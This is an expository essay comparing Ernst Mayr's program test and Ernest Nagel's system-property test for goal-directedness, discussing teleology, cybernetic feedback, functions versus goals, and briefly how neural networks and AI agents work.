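# Mayr's Program Test and Nagel's System Test for Goal-Directedness

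## The problem Mayr and Nagel set out to solve

A goal-directed process has a goal and not merely an endpoint, but biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what the difference is. Explanation by ends or goals is called teleology, a word the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Writers also use the word for the phenomena that seem to need such explanation, such as an egg growing into an adult. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, and Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, developed rival tests for goal-directedness, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. Mayr asked whether a program guides the process, while Nagel asked how the parts of the system are organized.

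The tests have to sort cases like these. A salmon swims up a river to the stream where it hatched. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees by switching a furnace on and off. A stone dropped down a well falls to the bottom. Each ends in a state an observer could have predicted. Most people would say that the salmon has a goal and the stone doesn't, but they would hesitate over the thermostat.

Physicists before Newton treated even a stone's fall as goal-directed, because they held that bodies have natural places. Nagel made this point in 1961, in a passage that Suppes (2012) quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. Nagel concluded that it was at least an open question whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis, since people may draw it differently as their knowledge changes.

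### Three worries about teleology

One worry is what philosophers call the problem of backward causation. A cause comes before its effect or together with it, but the salmon's arrival comes after the swimming it is supposed to explain. If a bear catches the fish halfway, the explanation cites an event that never happens. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, raises the same puzzle about organs. A kidney must be in the body before it can filter blood, so how can the filtering explain why the kidney is there?

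Human action has a familiar explanation. A woman who exercises for her health is moved by her present thought of her future health, together with her other beliefs and desires, rather than by the future health itself. That thought comes before the exercise. This explanation requires a mind, so it may suit a person and perhaps a dog, but not a plant turning toward the light, which has no thought of the light. Critics of teleology therefore suspected that talk of goals in nature attributes human qualities to things that lack them. For this reason, Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when explaining animals and plants, and kept "goal-directed" as a purely descriptive term.

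Attributing goals to a plant raises the worry about a designer, because someone who insists that goals need a mind, and finds none in the plant, can look for one outside it. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that natural things that lack intelligence must have an intelligent being to direct them, just as an arrow needs an archer to aim it at its mark. The idea is older than Christianity, since Plato described living things as the work of a divine craftsman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* explains that Aristotle, by contrast, placed the goal of an organism's development inside the organism.

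Darwin's theory of natural selection explained the apparent design of organisms without a designer, and according to Mayr, by the 1940s no competent biologist still believed that evolution itself was heading for a goal. But even if evolution has no goal, a salmon that evolved can still have one. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) states the position that most later writers start from, which is that goal-directedness doesn't presuppose intelligent design, a vital force, conscious intention or backward causation. Mayr and Nagel both held this view, but they disagreed about what goal-directedness does presuppose.

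### Pittendrigh's new word

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested that his colleagues describe end-directed systems as "teleonomic", so that they could say a system is directed at an end without implying that the end causes the behavior. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, takes the core of the suggestion to be a separation of description from explanation. A biologist can watch a turtle swim ashore and lay her eggs, describe the swim as directed at egg-laying, and leave open what causes it. This separation is useful because a description that includes a theory of the cause has to be discarded if the theory is rejected.

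Hennig also points out that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used "teleonomic" in 1937, to describe people by what they seem to be trying to do instead of by hidden traits. He adds that Pittendrigh wrongly accused Aristotle of treating ends as causes that push and pull.

A more serious problem was that Pittendrigh supplied a word but no criterion for applying it. Mayr complained that others used it for almost any adaptation. He therefore restricted it to processes that owe their goal-directedness to a program, meaning roughly coded information that exists beforehand and steers the process. Hennig objects that this defeats the word's original purpose, because a process now counts as teleonomic by virtue of its explanation. The objection has some force, since nobody can apply Mayr's definition to the salmon's journey without taking a view of what is inside the salmon. Mayr would have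 accepted that consequence, because he thought philosophers had gone wrong by ignoring what biologists knew about the insides of organisms.

### The cybernetic proposal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had already proposed a different answer in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defining teleological behavior by the way it corrects its own errors. The paper became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

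The three men set aside what an object is made of and how it is built, and looked only at what goes in and what comes out. They then narrowed the field in steps:

- Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown object is passive, because its energy comes from the throw.
- Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.
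- Purposeful behavior is teleological if negative feedback controls it. That means that the object's behavior depends on its present margin of error, the gap between where it is and where the goal is, and that signals from the goal hold back movements that would overshoot.

Their model case was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A clock failed the test because its movement tends toward no final condition, even though people design clocks for a purpose. They did not discuss the thermostat, but it fits easily. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at T degrees, the error is 20 − T. The furnace runs while the error is positive, and the heat shrinks the error until the furnace stops. Every cause in this loop comes before its effect, and no part of the loop needs a mind. The stone fails because no signal from the bottom of the well alters its fall. The salmon passes to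 the extent that it uses cues from its home stream to correct its course.

The authors also drew an analogy from medicine. When feedback is poorly damped, a machine swings past its target by more each time. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The analogy proves little about how brains work, but it made it plausible that one kind of control operates in both machines and brains.

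"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also allows for purposeful behavior without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to be corrected on the way. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, resolves this apparent contradiction by distinguishing two senses of feedback. A signal from the frog triggers the strike, whereas signals from the target continue to steer the torpedo. But the strike still looks clearly goal-directed, so continuous correction can hardly account for all goal-directedness.

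Mayr's more basic complaint was that feedback only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise, and that what matters is whatever starts the pursuit. In an essay that Junger (1993) excerpts in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, he remarked that the person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and that the naval officer who releases the torpedo determines which ship it heads for. This is true, but Mayr was explaining where the goal came from, while Rosenblueth and his colleagues wanted to know what it is for behavior to be directed at a goal. Much of the later disagreement between Mayr and Nagel is about whether a test of goal-directedness has to answer both questions.

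### Nagel's three views

In lectures at Columbia in March 1977, Nagel distinguished three views of goal-directedness, which Okasha (2022) sets out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. According to the intentional view, the standard case is a conscious agent who has a goal in mind and acts to reach it. The program view is essentially Mayr's. Nagel defended the system-property view, according to which goal-directedness is "a property of a system, in virtue of the organization of its parts". This view descends from the cybernetic proposal and from the work of Gerd Sommerhoff, who in 1950 looked for an account that would cover people, simpler organisms and machines.

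Nagel granted that the intentional view deals with the problem of backward causation, because an intention exists before the action it causes. But he objected that the view covers too few cases. People attribute goals to organisms that cannot have beliefs or intentions, and Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, gives protozoa and plants as examples. People also attribute goals to machines and to subsystems of organisms, such as the one that keeps the water content of human blood at about 90 percent.

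The philosopher Andrew Woodfield replied that the core concept of a goal involves wanting something, but that people extend it to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel applied this idea to a tadpole turning into a frog. The inner state there would have to be something like a complex set of genetic materials, and Nagel saw no useful sense in which genetic materials resemble a desire or a belief.

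Okasha thinks Nagel's argument is strong, since the growth of a body is not much like the deliberate pursuit of an aim. But he adds that the tadpole refutes Woodfield only if its development really is goal-directed, which Nagel took for granted. A defender of the intentional view can say that goals in biology are partly a human projection, and that the tadpole does not literally have any. Mayr made the same assumption as Nagel. Both thought they already knew, apart from a few hard cases, which things have goals, and they checked their definitions against those judgments.

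Nagel held that a goal-directed system must show plasticity, which is reaching the same goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence, which is keeping to the goal by compensating for disturbances. He also required "orthogonality", which means that the system's variables can take their values independently of one another. This requirement was meant to exclude things like a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. It is unrelated to the "orthogonality thesis" in AI, which says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

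### Goals and functions

The two tests apply only to goals, which are easy to confuse with functions. A thing's function is what it is for. On the standard account in biology, this is the effect for which natural selection favored it. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, and the sound it makes is a by-product. Any trait may have a function, but only processes and behavior can have goals. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

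The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a behavior's function and its goal can differ, though they often seem to be the same. Saying that a bird's dance has the function of attracting mates, for example, is nearly the same as saying that attracting mates is its goal. But some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day, and Wright said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experiments with artificial light can establish. The function of the behavior is to keep their oxygen supply constant, which it does because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

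Okasha corrects the biology. Light is indeed the main cue that the plankton respond to, but the benefit that selection favored is more likely to be something correlated with light level, such as safety from predators. Okasha still concludes that a function can differ from a goal, because the function can be a correlate of the goal. Under a laboratory lamp, the animals might keep to their preferred light level perfectly without being any safer from predators.

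Okasha is less convinced by Wright's further claim that a function could be a later consequence of the goal. Suppose a behavior brings about goal g, which in turn brings about a benefit c. If c improves survival or reproduction, then g does too, by way of c, and a biologist could just as well call g the function. Which of the two to call the function is partly a matter of convention.

Goals and functions also require different evidence. An experimenter can find the plankton's goal by moving the lamp and watching where they go, but finding the function requires working out what the behavior did for their ancestors.

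### Neural networks and AI agents

Machines were part of this debate from the beginning. Mayr compared the purposive action of an animal with that of a programmed computer. Unlike the computers of his day, the systems that people now call AI follow instructions that nobody wrote out.

A neural network is a calculation that turns input numbers, which may stand for a text or an image, into output numbers. It consists of many simple units arranged in layers. A unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, multiplies them by its weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds the products to get w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It then applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, which determine what it does with any input.

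Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. A computer runs the network on an example, scores the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. The developers choose the examples and the scoring method but not the individual weights, and they often cannot say what a particular weight contributes.

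An AI agent is a trained model that other software runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a command to edit a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input, and the model then outputs its next action. An agent repairing a faulty program might change a line, run the program's tests, read the error messages and change another line. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, but its input grows to include what the agent has tried and what happened.

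## Sorting a process into Mayr's kinds

Mayr thought that philosophers had failed to explain teleology because they were looking for one explanation of several different things. In 1992 he divided what people had called "teleological" into four kinds: teleomatic processes, teleonomic processes, adapted features and cosmic teleology. He set them out as a list, but a reader can turn his definitions into questions and ask them in order:

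1. Is it a process or a standing feature of an organism? A standing feature that natural selection has shaped, such as an eye, is an adapted feature. It may serve a goal-directed process, but it has no goal of its own.
2. If it is a process, do natural laws and the surrounding conditions bring about the end state without any program? Then the process is teleomatic, and it has an endpoint but no goal.
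3. Does a program control the process and lead it toward the end state? Then the process is teleonomic, and the end state is its goal.

Cosmic teleology has no place in this sequence, because it is a supposed direction of the world as a whole.

### Endpoints without goals

A stone's fall down a well is teleomatic. Gravity pulls the stone down until it hits the bottom. The cooling of a red-hot piece of iron is also teleomatic, but it stops when the iron has no more excess heat to lose. If the iron starts at temperature T₀ and its surroundings are at Tₛ, its temperature after time t is roughly Tₛ + (T₀ − Tₛ)e^(−kt), where k depends on the metal and on the size and shape of the piece. The second term shrinks toward zero whatever T₀ is, so every piece ends up at the temperature of its surroundings. According to Mayr, all teleomatic processes end in one of these two ways, by meeting an outside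 obstacle or by using up a potential.

Some writers had called a process teleological if it persists toward an endpoint under varying conditions. Mayr replied that they would then have to include rivers, since a river flows into the ocean. The example fits their definition well because a river flows around a fallen tree and still reaches the ocean. Radioactive decay, like a river's flow, is teleomatic. Each atom in a lump of uranium has a fixed chance of decaying in a given period, so the amount of uranium falls over time.

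Mayr's quick check for these cases is to ask "what for?", a question that makes no sense when lightning strikes a tree. He also complained that philosophers used the Greek word *telos* both for a goal and for the mere end of something. In the second sense, the telos of a rainstorm is the moment the rain stops. An observer can identify that moment only afterwards, whereas the goal of a teleonomic process exists from the start.

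### Processes with goals

The development of an egg is the standard example of a teleonomic process. Aristotle took the telos of a fertilized egg to be the adult it grows into, and Mayr agreed. The program is in the egg before the first cell division, so nothing in the future has to cause its development. Mayr quotes the cell biologist E. B. Wilson, who in 1925 attributed the egg's orderly division to an underlying organization that precedes it. Wilson admitted that almost nothing was known about the nature of this organization.

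The goal of migration is a geographical position. Philosophers had objected to sentences such as "the wood thrush migrates to warmer climates in order to escape the winter". Mayr accepted them, provided that "in order to" refers to a program in the bird and to the natural selection that produced it.

The circulation of the blood is harder to classify, because blood moves in a loop and has no destination. But Mayr allows the endpoint of a teleonomic process to be a physiological function, which here could be supplying the tissues with oxygen. Okasha accordingly gives the circulation as an example of a teleonomic process, with the heart as the organ that carries it out.

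Mayr insists that every chemical step in the running of a program obeys natural laws. The second question is therefore whether laws and conditions account for the end state without a program, not whether the process obeys laws, since all processes do.

### Adapted features

Immanuel Kant called the heart a teleological organ because it pumps blood. In *Changing ideologies*, an interview from October 1997, Mayr objects that the heart belongs with things that involve no movement and no endpoint. But the heart does move, beating some 100,000 times a day. Mayr needs the distinction behind Okasha's remark about antlers, here between the heart's beating, which can have a goal, and the heart itself, which can't.

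Mayr had another reason not to call hearts and eyes "teleological". Older writers had used the word because they believed that a purposeful force, usually God, had produced such features. On Darwin's theory, an organ's usefulness results from its history but was never the aim of it.

Mayr did not want to call them "functional systems" either, because biologists use "function" in two senses. In the physiological sense, the function of a rabbit's legs is locomotion. The legs also have a biological role, such as escaping from predators or finding a mate, which only evolution explains. Mayr did not object to biologists asking what an organ is for. William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood in the seventeenth century, said he got the idea by wondering why the veins had valves.

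Mayr tentatively suggests that adapted features might count as somatic programs, meaning programs laid down in the body during development, because they carry out teleonomic activities. This blurs the boundary between his kinds, since the heart would then be both a product of selection and a program for the circulation, and the scheme is clearer without it.

### Natural selection

Natural selection produces adapted features, and many of Darwin's supporters and opponents took selection itself to be teleological. Mayr grants that it is an optimization process but denies that it has a definite goal. Selection acts on the individuals of one generation and begins again with the next. What it favors keeps changing, so evolution repeatedly changes direction and often leads to extinction. A biologist may write that species evolved barriers to interbreeding "to protect their genetic integrity", but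 this only means that individuals that avoided hybridizing left more offspring than those that didn't.

The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala disagreed. Hulswit's *Teleology* (1996), a critique of Mayr's theory, quotes him as saying that evolution is directed at producing DNA that improves a population's reproductive fitness, though not at producing particular organisms. Mayr answered that survival and reproductive success are too general to be goals. If they counted, he said, extinction would be the goal of every evolutionary line, because 99.9 percent of them have died out.

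Hulswit replies that all goals are general, since someone who wants an apple pie wants a certain kind of pie, not a particular one. Hulswit also argues that a goal should explain the process that produced a line of organisms, which reproductive success does and extinction doesn't. Both replies seem right, and the first holds for animals too, since a salmon returns to its stream and not to an exact spot in it. But they don't show that selection has a goal. By Mayr's test it would need a program, and evolution as a whole has none.

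Natural selection still has no clear place in the scheme. It is a process without a program, so it should count as teleomatic under the second question. Yet Mayr first presents his third kind as a class of structures, then in his summary replaces it with the process that made them, listing "the achievement of adaptedness by natural selection" beside teleomatic and teleonomic processes.

### Why cosmic teleology has no instances

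Before the nineteenth century, most people believed that an inner tendency was moving the world toward greater perfection. Mayr considers three explanations of the changes that seemed to support this belief. A planner might direct them, a built-in program might guide them, or they might result from natural laws alone.

The second idea had a scientific version called orthogenesis, according to which an intrinsic drive pushes evolutionary lines in fixed directions. Biologists could check this, and the evidence went against it. The fossil record did not contain the perfectly straight series of forms that its supporters described. Differences in the growth rates of body parts explained some seemingly excessive structures more simply, and nobody could find a genetic mechanism for the drive. Mayr thinks competition and the invasion of new habitats explain the apparent rise from bacteria to humans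 well enough.

Mayr also argues by elimination that nothing remains in the category "teleological" once we remove the other three kinds. This shows that cosmic teleology is unnecessary, but not that a planner is impossible. The evidence against orthogenesis is the stronger part of his case.

### How the definitions changed

In 1961 Mayr restricted "teleonomic" to "systems operating on the basis of a program, a code of information" (quoted in Junger). Under that definition, a programmed computer qualified. In *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*, Mayr (1974) replaced systems with processes and behaviors, because being directed at a goal implies that something is happening, whereas a system can be inactive. A teleonomic process was now one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". He also extended the term to human artifacts such as loaded dice, which a cheat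 has weighted to produce the result he wants.

In 1992 Mayr kept the definition but, after criticism, withdrew its extension to artifacts, which he called "only analogs" of teleonomic things. In *Teleology*, a chapter of his book *What Makes Biology Unique?*, Mayr (2004) narrowed the definition further by requiring that the process owe its goal-directedness to "an evolved program". He also required a genetic program for true teleonomic activity.

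In the essay that Junger excerpts, Mayr called a program's origin "quite immaterial" to whether a process is teleonomic. The program could have come from selection, one lucky mutation or learning. In the 2004 chapter, he still treats origin as irrelevant to the definition of a program, but he now considers it relevant to the definition of a teleonomic process.

Mayr also reversed his position on which causes "teleonomic" covers. Biologists distinguish proximate causes, such as the shortening days that prompt a bird to migrate, from ultimate causes, which lie in the evolutionary history of its species. In 1992 Mayr wrote that "teleonomic" deals strictly with proximate causes. In 2004 he wrote that it deals strictly with ultimate ones, without explaining the change there. The earlier statement fits his test better, because a program that guides a bird's migration is a proximate cause, regardless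 of the program's history.

Mayr's last change was to add a fifth kind, purposive behavior. He had left intentions out in 1992 because the psychology was controversial. By the 1997 interview he counted five kinds, and in 2004 he wrote that research on animals had convinced him he was mistaken. Jays bury acorns and pine seeds in the fall and remember where to find them at the end of winter. Lionesses may split into two groups, one of which cuts off the prey's escape. Mayr saw no difference in principle between such planning and human planning.

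Mayr claims that each of the five kinds needs an entirely different explanation, but this is doubtful here. He had already listed food-getting among teleonomic activities, and a lioness's hunt is surely food-getting. Okasha treats teleonomic and purposive behavior as two types of goal-directed behavior, and adds that Mayr can't easily explain why conscious purposes belong in that group. They seem to belong because the animal has its goal in mind, not because it has an evolved program.

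### Uranium, stones and clocks

Mayr's scheme depends on the distinction between teleomatic and teleonomic processes. Nagel challenged that distinction with the example of uranium's radioactive decay, and the German philosopher Eve-Marie Engels used a falling stone. As Mayr reports the argument, both outcomes are predictable, so the uranium and the stone are programmed as much as any organism, and the two kinds of process are the same.

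Mayr denies that predictability makes something a program. He says Engels would have to call a stone that falls and kills someone in the mountains "programmed" to kill. This example is weaker than he thinks, because Engels's argument starts from predictable outcomes, and nobody can predict from gravity alone that a stone will hit a hiker. She could answer that the stone's program covers only falling.

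His better reply is that every piece of uranium decays by the same laws, while programs are highly specific and often unique. Of N₀ atoms of one isotope, about N₀e^(−λt) remain after time t, and λ is the same for every sample of that isotope, so knowing the substance and the amount is enough to predict the outcome. That isn't enough for eggs. A frog's egg and a newt's egg contain the same kinds of molecules, and their DNA is made of the same four chemical units. Much of what makes one a frog and the other a newt is the order of those units, which a list of substances would leave out.

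The reply works against radioactive decay but fails as a general test, because many specific arrangements are not programs. A river's course depends on the shape of its valley, which no other river shares. The valley is material, existed before the water, and determines where the water ends up. Mayr would say that a valley contains no coded instructions, and most people would agree. But that excludes the river because its valley lacks a code, not because the valley lacks specificity. Programs also don't have to be unique, since identical twins begin with nearly the same one.

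Okasha reports a further objection from Nagel. Mayr had described teleomatic processes as reaching their ends automatically. But clocks also work automatically, so if that word excludes stones from the teleonomic processes, it also excludes clocks, which Mayr wanted to include. Mayr later treated artifacts as mere analogs, which removes the problem for clocks but not for organisms. An eyelid closes automatically when something flies toward the eye, and Mayr counts this reflex as programmed. He therefore can't use "automatic" to separate the two kinds and has to rely on the program alone. According to Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel concluded that it is hard in general to tell teleomatic from teleonomic processes.

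### The Peircean criticism

Hulswit goes further and rejects the division itself. He draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a final cause is a general type of result that a process tends to produce by one route or another, rather than a future event. On this view every process has some degree of finality, though the degree is negligible in processes we call mechanical.

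Mayr and Hulswit both appeal to Peirce's suggestion that processes such as the spreading of a gas be called "finious", in case "teleological" was too strong. Mayr takes this as support for treating inanimate processes as a separate kind. Hulswit takes it to mean that they are teleological in a weak sense, because statistical laws, rather than the pushes of individual molecules, explain why the gas always ends up evenly spread.

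Hulswit then criticizes the marks Mayr used in 1974 to distinguish teleomatic processes. Like Nagel, he argues that "automatic" does not set them apart, since Mayr himself called teleonomic processes "strictly causal and mechanistic". He adds that whether an obstacle is external depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, since the ground is outside the stone but inside the system of stone and Earth. His last example is a runner who sprints to exhaustion and so uses up a potential, though running a race is plainly goal-directed. These criticisms are sound if Mayr meant the marks as tests. But he may have meant only to describe how teleomatic processes end, in which case the runner is not a counterexample.

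The criticism of programs matters more. Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward an end. Hulswit sets aside the words "coded or prearranged information", whose meaning he finds unclear, and observes that the rest fits a law of nature such as gravity, which also leads things toward an end. But those words were supposed to exclude gravity. Mayr also required a program to be something material, and nobody can remove or replace the law of gravity the way a biologist can remove or replace the particular copy of DNA in an egg.

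Hulswit also disputes that a program is material. Different materials can carry the same information, so he concludes that information is general and that a program is a good example of a final cause in Peirce's sense. Mayr can reply that each copy of the program is still physical and has ordinary physical effects. But to explain why many eggs, developing under different conditions, all become frogs, a biologist has to cite what their copies have in common. Peirce would call that a final cause and Mayr a program, so to that extent they disagree about a name. Hulswit's complaint that Mayr left "coded or prearranged information" unclear is harder to answer, because no other part of Mayr's definition excludes the river.

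## Deciding whether a program guides the process

Mayr's short definition of a program, as coded or prearranged information that leads a process toward a goal, leaves it unclear why a river valley is not a program. The sentences around the definition in his 1992 article add more, and together they make a checklist. According to Mayr, a program:

1. is something material
2. exists before the process begins
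3. consists of coded or prearranged information
4. controls the process and leads it toward a goal
5. contains both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint.

A digital thermostat shows what the blueprint and the instructions might be. The blueprint is the number 20, stored in its memory. The instructions are a rule, also stored there, to run the furnace if the temperature is below that number and stop it otherwise. The thermostat needs both to control the temperature. An owner who changes 20 to 18 gives the device a new goal without changing the rule.

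This requirement deals with the river better than the phrase "coded or prearranged information" does, because no part of a valley separate from the channel specifies that the water will reach the ocean. If the slope of the channel counted as a blueprint, every cause would contain a blueprint of its effects, and the word would exclude nothing.

Two words in the definition still cause problems, and one of them is "goal". Mayr explains goal-directedness by the operation of a program, and then explains a program as something that leads a process toward a goal, which is circular. In 1974 he had written "a given end" instead, which avoids the circularity but also covers mere endpoints, such as the bottom of a well. Mayr can use the blueprint to solve this by saying that the goal is whatever end state the program specifies. This works only if an investigator can find out what the program specifies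 without first deciding what the goal is. She can do this with the thermostat by changing the stored number and observing the room's temperature.

The other word, "prearranged", suggests that someone or something did the arranging. If it only means "arranged beforehand", the valley qualifies. Mayr probably needed the word in 1974 because he then counted the weight in a loaded die as a program, and the weight is not a code.

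### How a program removes backward causation

The salmon's arrival can't cause the swimming that comes before it. Suppose instead that a program P in the fish specifies arrival at the home stream, A. The program causes the swimming, S, and the swimming normally leads to the arrival:

P → S → A

Both arrows run forward in time. The content of P makes it true that the salmon swims upstream in order to reach its home stream, and the arrival itself causes nothing in the process. The explanation also holds if a bear catches the salmon halfway, because P was still in the salmon and moved it upstream.

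Mayr writes that the goal "does not lie in the future, but is coded in the program". This is slightly misleading, because the arrival does lie in the future and the fish contains only a specification of it. The explanation has the same structure as saying that the woman exercises because she is thinking of her health, but Mayr replaces the thought with a program, which an egg or a plant could also have.

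Only two items on the checklist do this, namely that the program is material and that it exists beforehand. Mayr recognized this in 1974, when he imagined a critic complaining that he had merely moved the difficulty from the word "teleological" to the word "program". *The Teleological Program* (Vitale, 2021) quotes his reply that a program is material and comes first "regardless of its definition". This should satisfy anyone who fears that goals must act backward from the future. It doesn't satisfy the critic, because the valley is also material and also comes first, so Mayr needs the rest of the checklist to tell a goal from an endpoint.

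### Closed, open and somatic programs

A closed program has its complete instructions in the DNA. Mayr thought most programs for the instinctive behavior of insects and lower invertebrates seemed closed. A caterpillar, for instance, spins a cocoon without ever having seen another do it.

An open program can take in further information during the animal's life. Mayr's example is imprinting, a kind of learning in which a young gosling becomes attached to a moving object that it meets soon after hatching and then follows it. The object is normally the mother, but goslings that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz hatched followed him instead. In terms of the checklist, the gosling hatches with inherited instructions for staying close to its parent, but its blueprint is incomplete until experience provides the object to follow.

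Mayr thought open programs control most behavior in higher animals, but he also found them in some invertebrates. A solitary wasp has to learn where its nest is, and other invertebrates learn which food suits them or which animals are dangerous. The same animal can therefore have both open and closed programs.

Mayr at first thought of programs only as DNA. He later added somatic programs, which are built into the body during development. When a turkey gobbler displays to a hen, a program in his central nervous system directly controls his movements, rather than the DNA in his cells. Genetic instructions guided the program's construction, but it now runs independently of them.

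A program is called open or closed according to where its information came from, and genetic or somatic according to where the program is now. The turkey's display could therefore be entirely innate and still run on a somatic program. The gosling's completed program must be at least partly somatic, because the image of Lorenz is learned and must be stored in the brain rather than in DNA.

Mayr sometimes stretched the idea much further. In the 1988 reprint of his early essay on causes in biology, he suggested that a breeding pair of birds obeys, "so to speak", a single program, which would have to be spread over two nervous systems. In 1992 he described each stage of an embryo as a somatic program for the next stage. For example, the embryos of land vertebrates develop arches like those that support the gills of fish. Mayr thought these were probably somatic programs, and that natural selection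 had kept them because removing them would disrupt later development.

This may well explain why the arches persist, but it is a weak reason for calling them programs. An arch is material, comes first and influences what forms next, but the same is true of a valley. The arch contains no obvious blueprint of the jaw or the ear bones that develop from it. If Mayr counts every stage that shapes a later one as a program, he gives up the requirement that best excludes the river.

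### Does a program's origin matter?

Mayr seems to contradict himself in his 1992 article. He writes that "each particular program is the result of natural selection", but two pages later he writes that the origin of a program is "quite irrelevant for its definition".

The statements are compatible if the first is a generalization about the programs that organisms have, rather than part of what "program" means. Similarly, all the wine in a cellar may come from France, even though "wine" does not mean "French wine". Mayr seems to have had this distinction in mind when the philosopher David Hull described Mayr's definition as historical. Mayr replied that a biologist analyzing a goal-directed process needs to know only that a program exists and is responsible for the process.

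However, the first statement is false even as a generalization. Natural selection gave the gosling its readiness to follow something, but not its memory of Lorenz. Mayr is more careful in the later sentence, where he attributes all *genetic* programs to evolution and allows that an open program can contain acquired information.

Mayr had good reasons for leaving history out of the definition. Nahas quotes his 1974 warning that combining current functioning with history of origin in one explanation "obscures definitions". A physiologist can study how the turkey's nervous system controls the display without knowing how the display evolved. If a mutation gave one bird a new and useful migration route, most people would say the bird had a destination on its first journey, before selection could favor the route.

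Nahas thinks Mayr can't exclude a program's history from his test. A program is an artifact, Nahas argues, and an artifact gets its purpose from whoever made it. If the genetic program gets its purpose in the same way, evolution must take the programmer's place. Mayr would then be treating evolution as a designer with goals, a view he firmly rejected.

Part of this objection concerns only the metaphor, and Mayr could answer that by "program" he means only what is on his checklist. But the objection also raises the harder question of what makes a stretch of DNA an instruction for building a frog, rather than just one of the frog's many causes. The obvious answer is a historical one, that selection preserved the DNA because it helped to build frogs.

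The thermostat example suggests that Mayr doesn't always need history. The stored 20 specifies the goal because the device compares it with the temperature of the room. If a power surge had put the number there by accident, the thermostat would still heat the room to 20 degrees. Mayr's claim that origin is irrelevant is therefore defensible for systems with a stored value that they compare with a measured one. For other systems, he offers no way to interpret the blueprint without appealing to its history.

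### Loaded dice, clocks and computers

In 1974, Mayr still counted artifacts as teleonomic. He said he had deliberately chosen his definition to avoid drawing a line between apparently purposive organisms and machines. He suggested that the weight in a loaded die might be the simplest program, and he described a clock as programmed to strike on the hour. In 1992, he reclassified artifacts as mere analogs, arguing that truly teleonomic activities require a program.

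Vitale calls this reversal paradoxical because Mayr excludes artifacts from a class that he defines by comparison with an artifact, the computer program. In the 1992 article, Mayr asserts a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists, which would mean that a computer has a program in the same sense as a turkey does. He also asks whether anyone could explain a computer by natural laws alone, without mentioning information and instruction.

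Vitale is right about computers. But Mayr's examples differ from one another, and the checklist separates them:

- **A loaded die** contains a weight that is material, is there before the throw, and makes a six more likely. But the die has no blueprint of a six apart from the position of the weight, and no instructions for using one. It resembles the valley, so Mayr was right to drop it.
- **A striking clock** is closer to having a program. In one traditional design, a wheel with unevenly spaced notches determines how many times the hammer strikes at each hour. The spacing is a simple code for the numbers from one to twelve, and the rest of the mechanism turns it into strokes.
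- **A computer** running the thermostat's rule meets every requirement, since the stored number and the rule are separate and each has its own effect.

To exclude the computer, Mayr would need a requirement about where programs come from, like the one he added in 2004. His 1992 definition had no such requirement, so it gave him no reason to treat the computer as a mere analog.

### Mayr's dispute with cybernetics

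Mayr accepted much of what Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had said about feedback. He credited them with seeing that goal-directed behavior is active and directed toward something. He also agreed that embryos need feedback, because disturbances constantly threaten to push their development off course. But he called feedback devices "only executive mechanisms" that operate while a program runs, and gave the main role to the mechanisms that "initiate" the behavior.

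Mayr's best case is development. In the cybernetic account, signals from the goal correct the behavior, but a tadpole can't receive signals from the adult frog it will become, because that frog does not exist yet. According to Nahas, the philosopher Richard Taylor raised this kind of objection against the cyberneticians in 1950. Something already in the tadpole has to guide its development instead, and a program could do so.

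Even in a thermostat, feedback alone doesn't determine the goal. The error is 20 − T, where T is the room temperature. The air in the room supplies only T, so the 20 has to come from somewhere else.

Mayr's remark that the owner, not the thermostat, determines the temperature of the house conflicts with his view that origins are irrelevant. Once the owner has entered a temperature, the device keeps it even if she moves away, and her contribution is now part of the setting's history. If that history is irrelevant, a thermostat with a stored setting has its own program, and feedback is how the program works. But if the owner still matters because she gave the device its goal, then natural selection should matter in the same way for a bird.

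Mayr's examples also fail to distinguish between starting a process and setting its goal. The naval officer does both, deciding when to fire the torpedo and which ship to fire it at. The thermostat's owner sets the temperature, but the cooling of the room starts the furnace. Likewise, shortening days may start a bird's migration without specifying where the bird will go. "Initiate" is therefore the wrong word, because Mayr needs to identify whatever sets the goal. The requirement of a blueprint expresses this better.

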